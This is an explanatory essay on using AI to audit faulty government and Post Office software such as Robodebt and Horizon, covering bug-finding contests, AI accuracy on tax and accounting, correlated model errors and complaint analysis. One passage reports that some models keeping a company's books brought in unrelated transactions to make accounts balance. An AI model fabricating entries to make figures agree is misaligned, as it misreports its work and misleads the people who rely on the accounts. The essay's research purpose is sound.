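The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* describes how, from July 2016, an online system compared the pay that employers reported to the tax office with the earnings on people's benefit records. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's total evenly over a period, often the employment dates the employer had given. Accurate dates would have protected a recipient who earned A$26,000, all of it before her claim. But if the employer's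 record covered the whole year, the system divided A$26,000 by 26 and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit.

Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives the rates for early 2016. The full Newstart payment for a single person was A$532.20 a fortnight, including a small energy supplement. She could earn A$102 a fortnight without losing any of it. The payment then fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned between A$102 and A$252, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The calculation below leaves out rent assistance and Working Credit, a scheme that let people keep more of their benefit when they took up work.

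| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000.00 |
| Lost at 50 cents in the dollar | A$0 | A$75.00 |
| Lost at 60 cents in the dollar | A$0 | A$448.80 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$532.20 | A$8.40 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,918.60 | A$109.20 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$6,809.40 |

Averaging creates a false debt of A$6,809.40, which is 98% of everything she received.

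An ordinary accounting check would miss this error because averaging leaves her annual income at A$26,000, so the yearly totals would still match. Comparing the program's calculation with the law exposes it. Newstart's income test, in Module G of section 1068 of the *Social Security Act 1991*, applies to each fortnight's income, but the program used one twenty-sixth of a year's income. Government lawyers had already identified this flaw in 2014. Terry Dwyer, a former adviser in the prime minister's department, commented under an article on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that finding it takes less than 15 minutes with the legislation.

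An auditor can also expose the error by moving income between fortnights. Suppose a second woman earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed Newstart for the same 13 fortnights and hid her earnings. She does owe A$6,809.40, nearly all of the benefit she received. The program would give both women this debt because it uses only the annual total, but the first woman owes nothing under the Act, because the debt depends on when the income was earned.

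After finding the flaw, an auditor needs to work out how many people it affects. Peter Whiteford, the social policy researcher who wrote the Austaxpolicy article, analysed departmental data for the royal commission and found that, of the Newstart recipients who had income, only about 5% earned a stable amount over the year. More than 90% of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight. Part-year claims were also common, with about 500,000 people joining Newstart and 325,000 leaving it in 2015-16. The department already held the data behind these figures, so an auditor could have calculated them before the first notice went out.

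Averaging variable income did not always produce a false debt, however. Someone on Newstart all year who earned A$500 one fortnight and nothing the next should have had her payments reduced by A$223.80 every two fortnights. If the department averaged her income to A$250 a fortnight, it would reduce them by only A$148. Comparing the method with the law can show that the method is wrong, but finding out who lost money and how much requires rerunning the cases with fortnightly pay records, which cannot be recovered from the tax office's annual totals.

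### A Horizon bug that broke double entry

Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, so that the two entries cancel out. If a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by the same amount. If one entry is wrong, the totals immediately fail to match. Worden told the court that this makes errors much easier to trace, because the size of the mismatch is a "telltale number" to look for.

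In 2010 a bug in the new version of Horizon broke this rule. The document that Seema Misra's defence never saw described this bug. When a subpostmaster closed the accounts for a trading period and the count did not match Horizon's figure, Horizon offered to move the difference into a local suspense account, which holds unresolved differences. If the subpostmaster pressed "cancel" and then closed the period in the same session, the difference disappeared from the screen but remained in the Post Office's central records.

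Here is a simplified example. Horizon expects £10,000 in cash and the subpostmaster counts £9,891, so the branch is £109 short. Horizon should reduce the recorded cash to £9,891 and put £109 into suspense, so that the two still add up to £10,000. With the bug, the cash falls to £9,891 and nothing goes into suspense. The check that catches this is

opening balance + receipts − payments = closing cash and stock + suspense.

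The right-hand side is now £109 too low, the amount that disappeared. The check needs the branch's opening and closing balances, every transaction in between, and its suspense account. The new version of Horizon kept all branches' transactions in one central database, so Fujitsu could have run the check on the whole network without visiting any branches. Finding the cause would also require a record of which buttons the subpostmaster had pressed.

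Fujitsu did monitor for such mismatches. It also learned of a £109 discrepancy from a subpostmaster's call on 13 September 2010, and by 14 October it had a tested fix ready for release. But Fraser knew of no time the Post Office had accepted that the bug existed before its solicitors' letter of July 2016. AI would have added little to a check that Fujitsu was already making, and the check by itself would not have alerted the branches.

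AI could have helped more before the software reached the branches. The Post Office argued that the bug needed an unusual sequence of events, while Fraser thought it quite likely that a subpostmaster with a discrepancy would sometimes press "cancel". A tester doesn't need to settle how likely a sequence is, because a computer can try them all. If a screen offers six choices, there are 7,776 sequences of five presses, and the computer can check the balance after each one. A language model can read the code, set up such tests for hundreds of screens and suggest which balances each screen should preserve.

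Double entry would not have caught every Horizon bug. At the Dalmellington branch in 2015, a subpostmaster tried to send £8,000 to a smaller branch she also ran, and a faulty screen let her repeat the transfer until Horizon had recorded £32,000. A repeated transfer can balance as well as the original. Fujitsu searched for cash pouches whose identification number appeared twice and found 112 possible cases spanning about six years, although its support centre had received only one call about the problem. The Post Office or the subpostmasters had corrected 108 of them at the time.

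| Fault | Check that exposes it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost discrepancies, 2010 | Receipts and payments agree after every closing | Balances, suspense account and all transactions |
| Callendar Square, 2000 to 2010: cash transfers within a branch could arrive twice | Each transfer out has exactly one transfer in | Transfer records from every counter |
| Suspense account, 2010 to 2013: old entries reappeared a year later | Opening balance plus logged transactions gives the suspense figure | Previous period's statement and the audit log |
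| Dalmellington, 2010 to 2015: repeated transfers | No cash pouch arrives twice | Pouch numbers across all branches |
| Robodebt averaging | Income used for a fortnight is the income earned in it | Fortnightly pay records |

Most of these checks are simple arithmetic once someone has thought of them, and a capable AI system could suggest many more than a small audit team would. But even if Horizon passed them all, that would not prove that a subpostmaster had lost the money. If Horizon never recorded a customer's deposit, its books would balance but the cash in the drawer would not match them.

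### What AI has found in real software

The best evidence on how well AI finds faults comes from computer security. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs. The seven teams' systems together found 54, or 86%, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. The systems searched 54 million lines of code in the final and took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

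They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers discovered at the same time. They produced repairs for 11 of these flaws, all in Java, and three of the repairs came without a demonstration that the flaw could be triggered, according to the slides for DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

The teams spent about US$359,000 in the final, or roughly US$5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. DARPA's figure of about US$152 per task is lower because it counts every successful submission, such as a proof that a flaw exists, a repair or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. A single auditor would not pay for seven competing systems, so finding one flaw would probably cost something between the two figures. Either amount would be small beside the cost of the subpostmasters'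 litigation.

Language models accounted for only US$82,000 of the spending. Most of the rest went on computing power, which such systems use largely to run programs repeatedly with different inputs. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest that covers more than its scores, describes technical advances but also limitations that researchers have yet to overcome.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to US$10,000 for each important project they helped to secure. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. General-purpose models have also become good at this work. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. AI companies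 have released stronger models since.

Firefox is old, widely used and heavily tested, and many skilled people had already looked for flaws in it. Few outsiders examine a government department's benefit software, so an AI auditor might find more flaws there. This is a guess, since security flaws differ from the errors that harmed subpostmasters and welfare recipients.

### Why a wrong balance is harder to confirm

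Many security flaws are easy to detect once triggered. If a program written in C reads beyond its allowed memory, a standard testing tool can stop it immediately and identify the line of code responsible. Anyone can repeat the run and get the same result without knowing what the program is for. An AI system can therefore check the flaws it suspects by trying to trigger them, and discard any it cannot confirm.

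A program with an accounting or legal error usually finishes normally and prints a plausible number, such as a debt of A$6,809.40. To know that the figure is wrong, an auditor needs another source for the right answer, which software testers call an oracle. Double-entry bookkeeping is a partial oracle because it reveals that some figure is wrong without showing the right one. On a point of law, a court is the only oracle that binds a government.

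Testers can sometimes manage without an oracle by comparing similar cases. For *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2023), Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with tax experts to write down how an American taxpayer's result should change when one fact changes. They then tested an open-source tax program against those expectations with thousands of invented taxpayers and found several bugs, including eligibility conditions that were missing from updated versions. Moving income between fortnights in the Robodebt example is the same kind of test. Someone still has to know that the result should change, and a person or an AI system that misreads the law will write the wrong test.

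### How well AI handles accounts and statutes

AI has done much worse on tests of accounting and tax law than in the security contests, although most of those tests used models that are now more than a year old.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave leading models everything they needed to prepare simplified American federal tax returns. The models got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible for credits. A return counted as wrong if any important figure was wrong, so the error rate for individual figures may be lower. But an AI auditor that made such mistakes while rerunning old benefit decisions would report errors in many correct ones.

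Penrose, which sells accounting software and so has an interest in the result, had models keep a real company's books for a year and compared their work with an accountant's. *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025) reported that the best models were over 95% accurate in the first months but below 85% by the end, as early mistakes carried forward. Some models also brought in unrelated transactions to make the accounts agree with the bank balance. This matters for any audit based on totals, because a model told to make the figures balance may invent an explanation. The Post Office pressed subpostmasters to do something close to this when they signed accounts they did not believe.

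A model asked about a well-known law may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text in front of it, and benefit rules change often enough for the learned version to be wrong. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested a 2022 model on questions about American tax law, and the model's best score was 71%. It did poorly on simple statutes invented for the study, which it could not have seen in training. Today's models are far better at reasoning, so that score is out of date, but there is still reason to test them on invented statutes.

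An audit is a somewhat different task from these tests. An auditor can notice that a program divides annual income by 26 where the law requires the income for each fortnight, even without calculating every debt correctly. Finding one contradiction between two texts is easier than applying a whole tax code without error, and a human lawyer can confirm the contradiction in minutes. Language models could probably have found Robodebt's flaw several years ago, but they might still miss a subtler one, such as a wrongly applied exception for people with partial capacity to work.

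An AI auditor's error rate also matters more when real errors are rare. Suppose it reviews 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. If it catches 90% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it reports 900 real errors and 4,950 false ones, so about five in six of its reports are mistaken. Officials who look into the first dozen reports may well conclude that the system is fine.

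### When false reports outnumber real ones

The volunteers who maintain curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have seen AI produce both useless and valuable reports. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's submissions were worthless machine-written text, and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to a few hours. At three people for one hour each, that is about 60 hours of work for every real flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to submit unchecked ones.

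But in September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers had sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools. Stenberg reports in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the list led to about 50 corrections, most of which fixed ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The tools had found places where the code did not do what its comments described or departed from the published standards for exchanging data over the internet. An auditor does something similar when comparing a benefit program with a statute. The method worked even on mature code that other tools had already examined many times.

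Rogers knew how to choose his AI tools and sort their output, while the people who used AI to send curl worthless reports left the checking to the maintainers. An institution that accepts AI-written fault reports from the public could be overwhelmed by worthless ones, as curl was, and one that does not want to find faults would have a good excuse to ignore them all. Requiring a reproducible example with each report would help. For a Horizon bug, that could be a sequence of button presses that makes £109 disappear. But a claimant without access to the system could not produce one, so the requirement would also shut out some people with genuine complaints.

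### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Another difficulty is that an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the system it examines if that system is a language model or if a language model wrote its code. An auditor is most useful when its mistakes are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes.

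Researchers compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set of 349 models, with more possible answers to each question, the average was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but using another company's model did not guarantee independence. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in over 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong, with no publicly known connection between them.

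More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same using a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If this trend continues, replacing an auditor with a better model would mean fewer auditing errors, but the audited system would also make a larger share of them.

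Suppose a benefits model picks the wrong one of four payment categories in 1,000 cases, and the AI auditor also gets 200 of those cases wrong. If the auditor's mistakes were random, it would choose the same wrong category in about 67 cases and approve those decisions. If it matched the model's wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would approve 120. It would flag the rest, though sometimes with the wrong correction. Real audits could do worse, because the 60% rate covers only cases that both models get wrong and does not measure how often that happens. Many benefit decisions are also yes or no, so two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

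Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers, as an auditor would. Each marker gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. Each marker also gave better models too little credit, because it failed to recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. A department that used an older, cheaper model to audit a newer one could therefore receive many false reports of error.

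Multiple-choice exams are only a rough guide to benefit decisions, but the researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. These ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the apparent shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the human raters.

The risk is smaller in checks that do not rely on a model's judgement. An auditor can use a language model to draft a rule, such as that receipts must equal payments, and then use ordinary software to add up the figures. Neither Horizon nor Robodebt used a language model, so an AI auditor would have had no special tendency to repeat their mistakes. The risk is greatest for matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant is credible. For these, an auditor needs a sample of cases that people have decided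 from the evidence, without seeing the model's answer.

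## Using AI to find patterns in complaints and outcomes

People who cannot see a system's code can still study how it affects people. A single subpostmaster who lost £2,000 during a transfer had only an unexplained loss, but if 60 had reported the same kind of loss in the same month, they would have had evidence about the Horizon software, even if none of them knew how it worked. Horizon's victims took about ten years to find each other, and AI could do much of the work of matching similar complaints.

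### How separate complaints become one fault

The first task is to group complaints by cause, which is hard because people describe the same problem in different ways. One subpostmaster might write that a transfer vanished, and another that the till was £2,000 short. A language model can read each complaint and record what the person was doing, which screen or letter was involved, the amount, the date and the place. Alternatively, software can convert each complaint into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and then look for clusters. Someone should still read a sample from each group, because complaints can look alike without sharing a cause, for example when the same AI tool drafted them.

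The next question is whether a group is larger than expected. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* or more in one year:

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to k − 1.

If a network normally gets 20 complaints a year about lost transfers, it will get 25 or more in about one year in six, so 25 complaints are weak evidence of a fault. The chance of 40 or more is about 1 in 19,000. These probabilities depend heavily on the normal rate, which has to be estimated from a period or a set of branches that the suspected fault did not affect.

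The last step is to look for what the cases have in common, such as a software release, a site or a date. Suppose half the branches receive a new version in March, and 48 of April's 60 complaints about lost transfers come from those branches. If the new version had nothing to do with the complaints, the chance of at least 48 coming from those branches would be about 1 in 600,000.

### Prosecutions before and after Horizon

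The Post Office could have applied the second step to its own prosecutions. The fullest count is in *Fifth Witness Statement of Simon Recaldin* (Recaldin, 2024), given to the public inquiry by the director of the Post Office unit for compensation and criminal appeals. It covers the Post Office's prosecutions in England and Wales, dated by when each investigation began. The middle column below counts cases that relied on Horizon data, or would have if the branch had already had Horizon. The last column counts those that involved a shortfall or an accounting discrepancy.

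| Investigation began | Comparable prosecutions, average per year | Shortfall-related, average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 | 5 | 2 |
| 1996–98 | 45 | 21 |
| 1999 | 101 | 22 |
| 2000 | 98 | 30 |
| 2001–04 | 73 | 32 |
| 2005–07 | 54 | 41 |
| 2008–09 | 70 | 65 |
| 2010–12 | 42 | 35 |

The rise in prosecutions came too early for Horizon to have caused it. All 101 comparable prosecutions in 1999, and 59 of the 98 in 2000, concerned branches where the investigation had started before Horizon was installed. In 2001, the first year in which every comparable case came from a branch that already had Horizon, there were 63 prosecutions. Whether that number is unusually high depends on which earlier years it is compared with. The chance of 63 or more is about 1 in 10^46 at the 1990–95 rate of 4.8 a year, but about four in five at the 1997–99 rate of 70 a year.

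The low figures for the early 1990s probably reflect missing records. Recaldin warns that the surviving spreadsheets contain only two convictions for the whole of the 1980s, which he considers unlikely. A minister told Parliament that 782 Post Office employees were convicted of dishonesty at work in 1986–87 alone (Hansard, 1993). Subpostmasters were not employees, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the minister's figure makes a rate of five cases a year hard to believe. According to the Post Office, recorded investigations of subpostmasters also rose from 67 in 1995 to 378 in 1998, so even before Horizon arrived it was either investigating more people or keeping better records.

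An apparent jump can also come from how someone sorts the cases. *Post Office scandal prosecutions data should have been a red flag*, an article in Significance by the journalist Mark Howarth and the biostatistician Sheila Bird, used figures the Post Office had given the inquiry. Convictions in shortfall cases rose from 40 in 1997–99 to 129 in 2000–02. Howarth and Bird divided the difference (89) by the square root of the sum (13) and got more than six standard deviations. They concluded that even a cursory glance should have raised suspicion.

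Recaldin's later figures remove most of that jump. Shortfall convictions rose only from 65 to 81 when cases were dated by the start of the investigation and the same types of case were counted throughout. The same formula gives 1.3 standard deviations for this rise, which could easily be chance. Dating by conviction had placed some cases after the roll-out even though the investigation began before the branch had Horizon.

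Shortfall prosecutions are more informative than total prosecutions because Horizon's bugs created false shortfalls. Many of the other cases were frauds involving pension and benefit payments, which typically left a branch's accounts balanced. Shortfall prosecutions averaged 21 a year from 1996 to 1999. At that rate, there would have been 63 from 2001 to 2003. There were 93, and the chance of at least that many at the earlier rate is about 1 in 4,000. An analyst with these figures could reasonably have raised an alarm by early 2004, three years before Lee Castleton lost his case and six years before Seema Misra's trial.

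The alarm would have been weaker than that figure suggests. The Poisson formula assumes that the variance of the yearly counts equals their average, but for comparable prosecutions in 2001–12 the variance was more than four times the average. Prosecutions are not independent, since a new team of investigators or a change of policy can produce many at once. Recaldin sees a clear correlation between Horizon's use and the number of shortfall cases, but he found no obvious spike at the roll-out and draws no definite conclusion about the cause.

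### Faulty software or better detection

Even a perfect count of prosecutions could not have shown whether Horizon was faulty. Prosecutions would rise if the software created false shortfalls, but also if it exposed thefts that paper accounts had hidden. If both explanations predict a doubling equally well, someone who thought theft ten times more likely than a software fault before seeing the figures should still think so afterwards. The Post Office believed that its subpostmasters were stealing, so it could have taken the increase as proof that Horizon worked.

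To separate the two explanations, an analyst has to find out whether shortfalls follow software versions and equipment or follow people.

| What changes | If the software or equipment is at fault | If a person is stealing or careless |
|---|---|---|
| Some branches get a new version first | Shortfalls change in those branches first | No link with the version |
| Engineers fix a bug | One kind of shortfall stops everywhere | No change |
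| A new subpostmaster takes over the same equipment | Shortfalls continue | Shortfalls stop |
| A subpostmaster moves to another branch | Shortfalls stay behind | Shortfalls follow |

Comparing shortfalls before and after each branch got Horizon would not be enough to show that the software was at fault, even though branches joined at different times, because any improvement in detecting theft would also have begun on the day of installation. Later releases and repairs are more useful for distinguishing software faults from theft, because a thief has no reason to start or stop stealing when Fujitsu changes the software.

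The comparisons that involve people can mislead. The 2010 bug appeared when a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" at a particular point, so someone with that habit could have triggered it at one branch after another. A rare, random bug may also not recur after a new subpostmaster arrives, which would make the previous one look guilty. An analyst would want several of these comparisons to agree across many branches before concluding anything about one person.

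Comparing regions could test another explanation, that the Post Office had become more willing to prosecute. In Scotland, public prosecutors rather than the Post Office decided whether to prosecute, and Howarth and Bird found between 8 and 15 convictions in each three-year period from 2000 to 2014. Scottish branches also used Horizon, so a difference from England would be better evidence about prosecutors than about software. But 53 convictions in 15 years are too few to provide strong evidence for or against this explanation.

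A language model could have helped with the tedious part of this work, such as extracting the date, terminal and type of loss from thousands of helpline calls and matching them to release notes. But it would have needed Fujitsu's release records as well as the Post Office's shortfall and personnel records. The test may no longer be possible for Capture, an earlier accounting program that about a tenth of branches used in the 1990s. The Post Office has found no complete list of the branches that had it, so it cannot identify which prosecutions relied on it.

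### The tribunal decisions on Robodebt

Robodebt produced better evidence, because a tribunal had already examined the cases and given reasons. Recipients who disputed a debt went first to a private hearing at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which did not publish decisions at that level. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a speech by the judge who was then the tribunal's president, reports the royal commission's totals. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the use of averaging to prove a debt in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the department lost the argument in 79% of these decisions. The department could have sought review at the tribunal's second level, where decisions were usually published, but it never did.

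Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the commission that she had not read one of the most important rulings. She said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 per person, though the staff had other work. A language model could sort a year's decisions in a day or two by recording how the department had calculated each debt, whether the tribunal accepted the calculation, and why.

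Sorting decisions by reason would have mattered because the 545 decisions on averaging were too few to noticeably change the department's overall rate of lost appeals. At 13,000 decisions a year, they were about 0.6% of the total over seven years. Looking only at decisions on averaging, a small number would have been enough to show a problem. Suppose recipients win 30% of ordinary appeals, and the department looks at the first 20 decisions on averaging. If averaging were no worse than its other methods, the chance of the department losing 16 or more would be about 1 in 180,000.

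The analysis could probably have produced a warning during 2017. In March of that year, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging could not legally establish a debt, and he did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019. If a warning had led it to act by the end of 2017, the practice would have ended almost two years earlier.

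It would also have given the Commonwealth Ombudsman evidence that did not depend on officials' accounts. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme operated consistently with legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation. The tribunal had made few of its decisions by April 2017, so counting them would probably not have changed the Ombudsman's report. Within months, though, the count could have given the Ombudsman a reason to look again.

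The department had less need of the analysis because its lawyers reviewed adverse decisions, including Carney's, and found no legal error on which to base a challenge. One recommendation, in May 2018, was not to challenge a decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department also relied on the minority of decisions in its favour to argue that the tribunal had not uniformly rejected the method. The royal commission found that those 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law. A language model reading the tribunal's reasons could have identified this omission, which would not appear in a count of wins and losses.

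So the analysis would have been most valuable to people outside the department, who could not see the decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish those with important legal or policy implications. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which took over in October 2024, must publish decisions that its president considers to have such implications, and the president must tell ministers about systemic problems found in its caseload. Kyrou believes that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

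The tribunal can still choose whether to publish other decisions. An outsider looking for a new fault needs the ordinary decisions too, because a pattern often consists of cases that nobody thought significant on their own. Kyrou also acknowledges that a department could avoid a ruling in a test case by settling on terms that suit the applicant, although the president could still refer the issue for investigation.

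### Studies of complaint and incident reports

Much of the research on complaints uses data from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because the bureau publishes its complaints and anyone can look for patterns in them without the banks' permission. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* used records that also gave each complainant's postcode, so researchers can compare places as well as companies.

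*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes several ways of analysing these complaints. Some software finds recurring topics without being told what to look for, and other software assigns complaints to known categories. Some language models classify complaints well without examples, and do better when first shown similar complaints that people have classified. Some researchers also try to predict whether a company will pay.

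Predicting which complaints lead to payment has limited value for finding faults, because the model learns how companies treat complainants, including any habit of refusing valid claims. If a company rejected every complaint about a faulty fee calculation, the model would learn to treat such complaints as weak. Grouping complaints by topic avoids this problem, but complaints about a topic such as "unexpected fees" may have a dozen unrelated causes.

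Measuring how upset people are has a similar weakness. *Distributional sentiment modeling and anomaly detection for consumer complaint assessment* (2026) notes that complaints need a finer measure than positive, neutral and negative, since nearly all are negative. Someone who loses £80 to a software bug may also write more calmly than someone angry about a queue.

How people write can influence the result in other ways. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of arbitrariness in language models' decisions on bank complaints, had a model rate separate features of each text, such as how clearly the writer alleged a specific bank error, and told it not to judge whether the complaint was justified. An investigator looking for faults could also assess a complaint's clarity separately from its merit, since a vague complaint may concern a real bug and a well-argued one may be mistaken.

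Automated analysis of safety reports has a longer history, and the published accuracy figures are mixed. In *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023), Archana Tikayat Ray and colleagues asked ChatGPT to identify the human factors, such as distraction or confusion, behind incidents that aviation staff had reported to a US government database. About 61% of the factors it named matched those safety analysts recorded. Today's models are much stronger, so the figure is probably out of date.

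In *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports by type and severity* (2017), Ying Wang and colleagues trained older machine-learning software on Australian hospital reports. In a test on a realistic mixture of reports, the software caught more than 80% of the most serious incidents. But because such incidents are rare, only around 7% to 11% of the reports it marked as most serious actually were.

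These studies measured how well software reproduced judgements that people had already made, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody has recognised. The closest example of early detection comes from monitoring outcomes. Frederic Resnic and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based, Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, followed 73,124 American patients who had received the Mynx, a device that seals the artery after a heart procedure. An automated system compared them with similar patients who had received other devices. Complications at the artery occurred in 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others, and the system raised its first alerts within 12 months of monitoring. Data from a later group of patients confirmed the alerts.

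A doctor using the device on 200 patients a year would have seen less than one extra complication annually, too few to notice. The system used conventional statistics, and it worked because hospitals had recorded what happened to every patient, including those who never complained. The researchers had also chosen in advance which device to examine. Capable AI could make such monitoring cheaper by extracting outcomes from written notes, and could track many more products at once.

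### People and records missing from the data

Complaints can reveal only the faults that people report. Fujitsu's support centre received only one call about the Dalmellington fault, and no method can find a pattern in a single complaint. Many Robodebt recipients paid without disputing the debt, and the patients whom the American health-risk algorithm passed over didn't know that it had assessed them. A system can look reliable when it mainly harms groups that complain less, perhaps because they speak little English or fear losing a benefit.

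An institution can avoid this problem by checking decisions at random, whether or not anyone has objected. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one affected case. A human reviewer, or an AI system whose work someone checks, would still have to recognise the error. Comparing outcomes for everyone, as in the study of the artery device, can find smaller effects, but it also requires the institution's records.

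Those records may be poor even when the institution cooperates. Recaldin (2023) explained in *Second Witness Statement of Simon Recaldin* that the Post Office's prosecution figures came from more than 100 spreadsheets that its security staff had kept by hand. Some spreadsheets counted three co-defendants as one case, while others counted them as three. The Post Office once reported 57 convictions in shortfall cases for the decade before Horizon, but Recaldin's 2024 table lists 87 for the 1990s. Any analysis based on the first figure would have exaggerated the increase after Horizon.

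Institutions can also be slow to provide the records they hold. In July 2012, while the Post Office was preparing a reply to a request from Alan Bates, a lawyer in its criminal team wrote in an email that it had kept a database of prosecutions only since 2009 (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). For earlier years, someone would have had to go through the files. When a member of the public asked for yearly figures in January 2024, the Post Office took more than seven months to reply (*Freedom of Information Request*, 2024). A language model could now read old case files far faster than a clerk, if the files still exist and the institution lets someone scan them.

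Officials may also fail to learn from the complaints they have, as suggested by the Commonwealth Ombudsman's criticism of how complaints about an Australian aged-care assessment tool were used.

### When most alarms are false

If real faults are rare, most alarms about clusters of complaints will be false, as with an AI auditor's reports on individual decisions. Suppose a tool sorts an institution's complaints into 1,000 clusters, of which 10 come from real faults. If it catches 90% of the real faults and wrongly flags 5% of the other clusters, it raises 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. An official who investigates five alarms chosen at random has a 42% chance of finding that all five are false. If they are, an institution that doesn't want to find faults could report that it looked into the tool's warnings and found nothing, and ignore the other 54 alarms, including all nine true ones.

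A second test can reduce the problem if its mistakes are independent of the first tool's. Investigators could check whether the complaints in each flagged cluster began after a particular software release, or rerun a few of the transactions. If that test also catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about eight real faults and two or three false ones remain. Roughly three in four of the remaining alarms are then real, but one more real fault is missed. A second language model reading the same complaints would be a poorer test, because the same wording may cause it to make the same mistakes.

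The institution usually decides whether to run the second test. When complaints are public, outsiders can do some of it by checking dates and comparing companies, but they can't rerun a transaction on a bank's or department's system. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu to check every cluster of unexplained shortfalls against Fujitsu's fault records. Subpostmasters could have compiled the clusters after 2009, but would still have needed a court order to check them against those records.

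## How quickly other faulty algorithms were corrected

Institutions have corrected other faulty algorithms at very different speeds. The city of Amsterdam dropped a biased fraud model within months of trying it on real applicants, while the Dutch tax authority kept one for about seven years. The best-documented recent case is in Australia. In November 2025 the government, which was well aware of Robodebt, automated its assessments for aged care at home and took away assessors' power to change the results.

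### The aged-care tool

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first have an interview with an assessor, who enters their answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets their funding level and another sets their priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The program, called Support at Home, has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

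The funding algorithm follows written rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. This makes it more like Robodebt's formula than a learned model, but the law gives no simple test of how much care a person needs. Ideally, the designers would have assessed many people, recorded the care they received, and checked which levels of care led to good results. Hindustan Times points out that there is no public evidence that they did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need.

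The tool also combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate. If each test were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 72% of people (0.97^11). Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's funding, so this is not an estimate of how often the tool goes wrong. Still, the soundness of each test is weak evidence that the combined result is sound.

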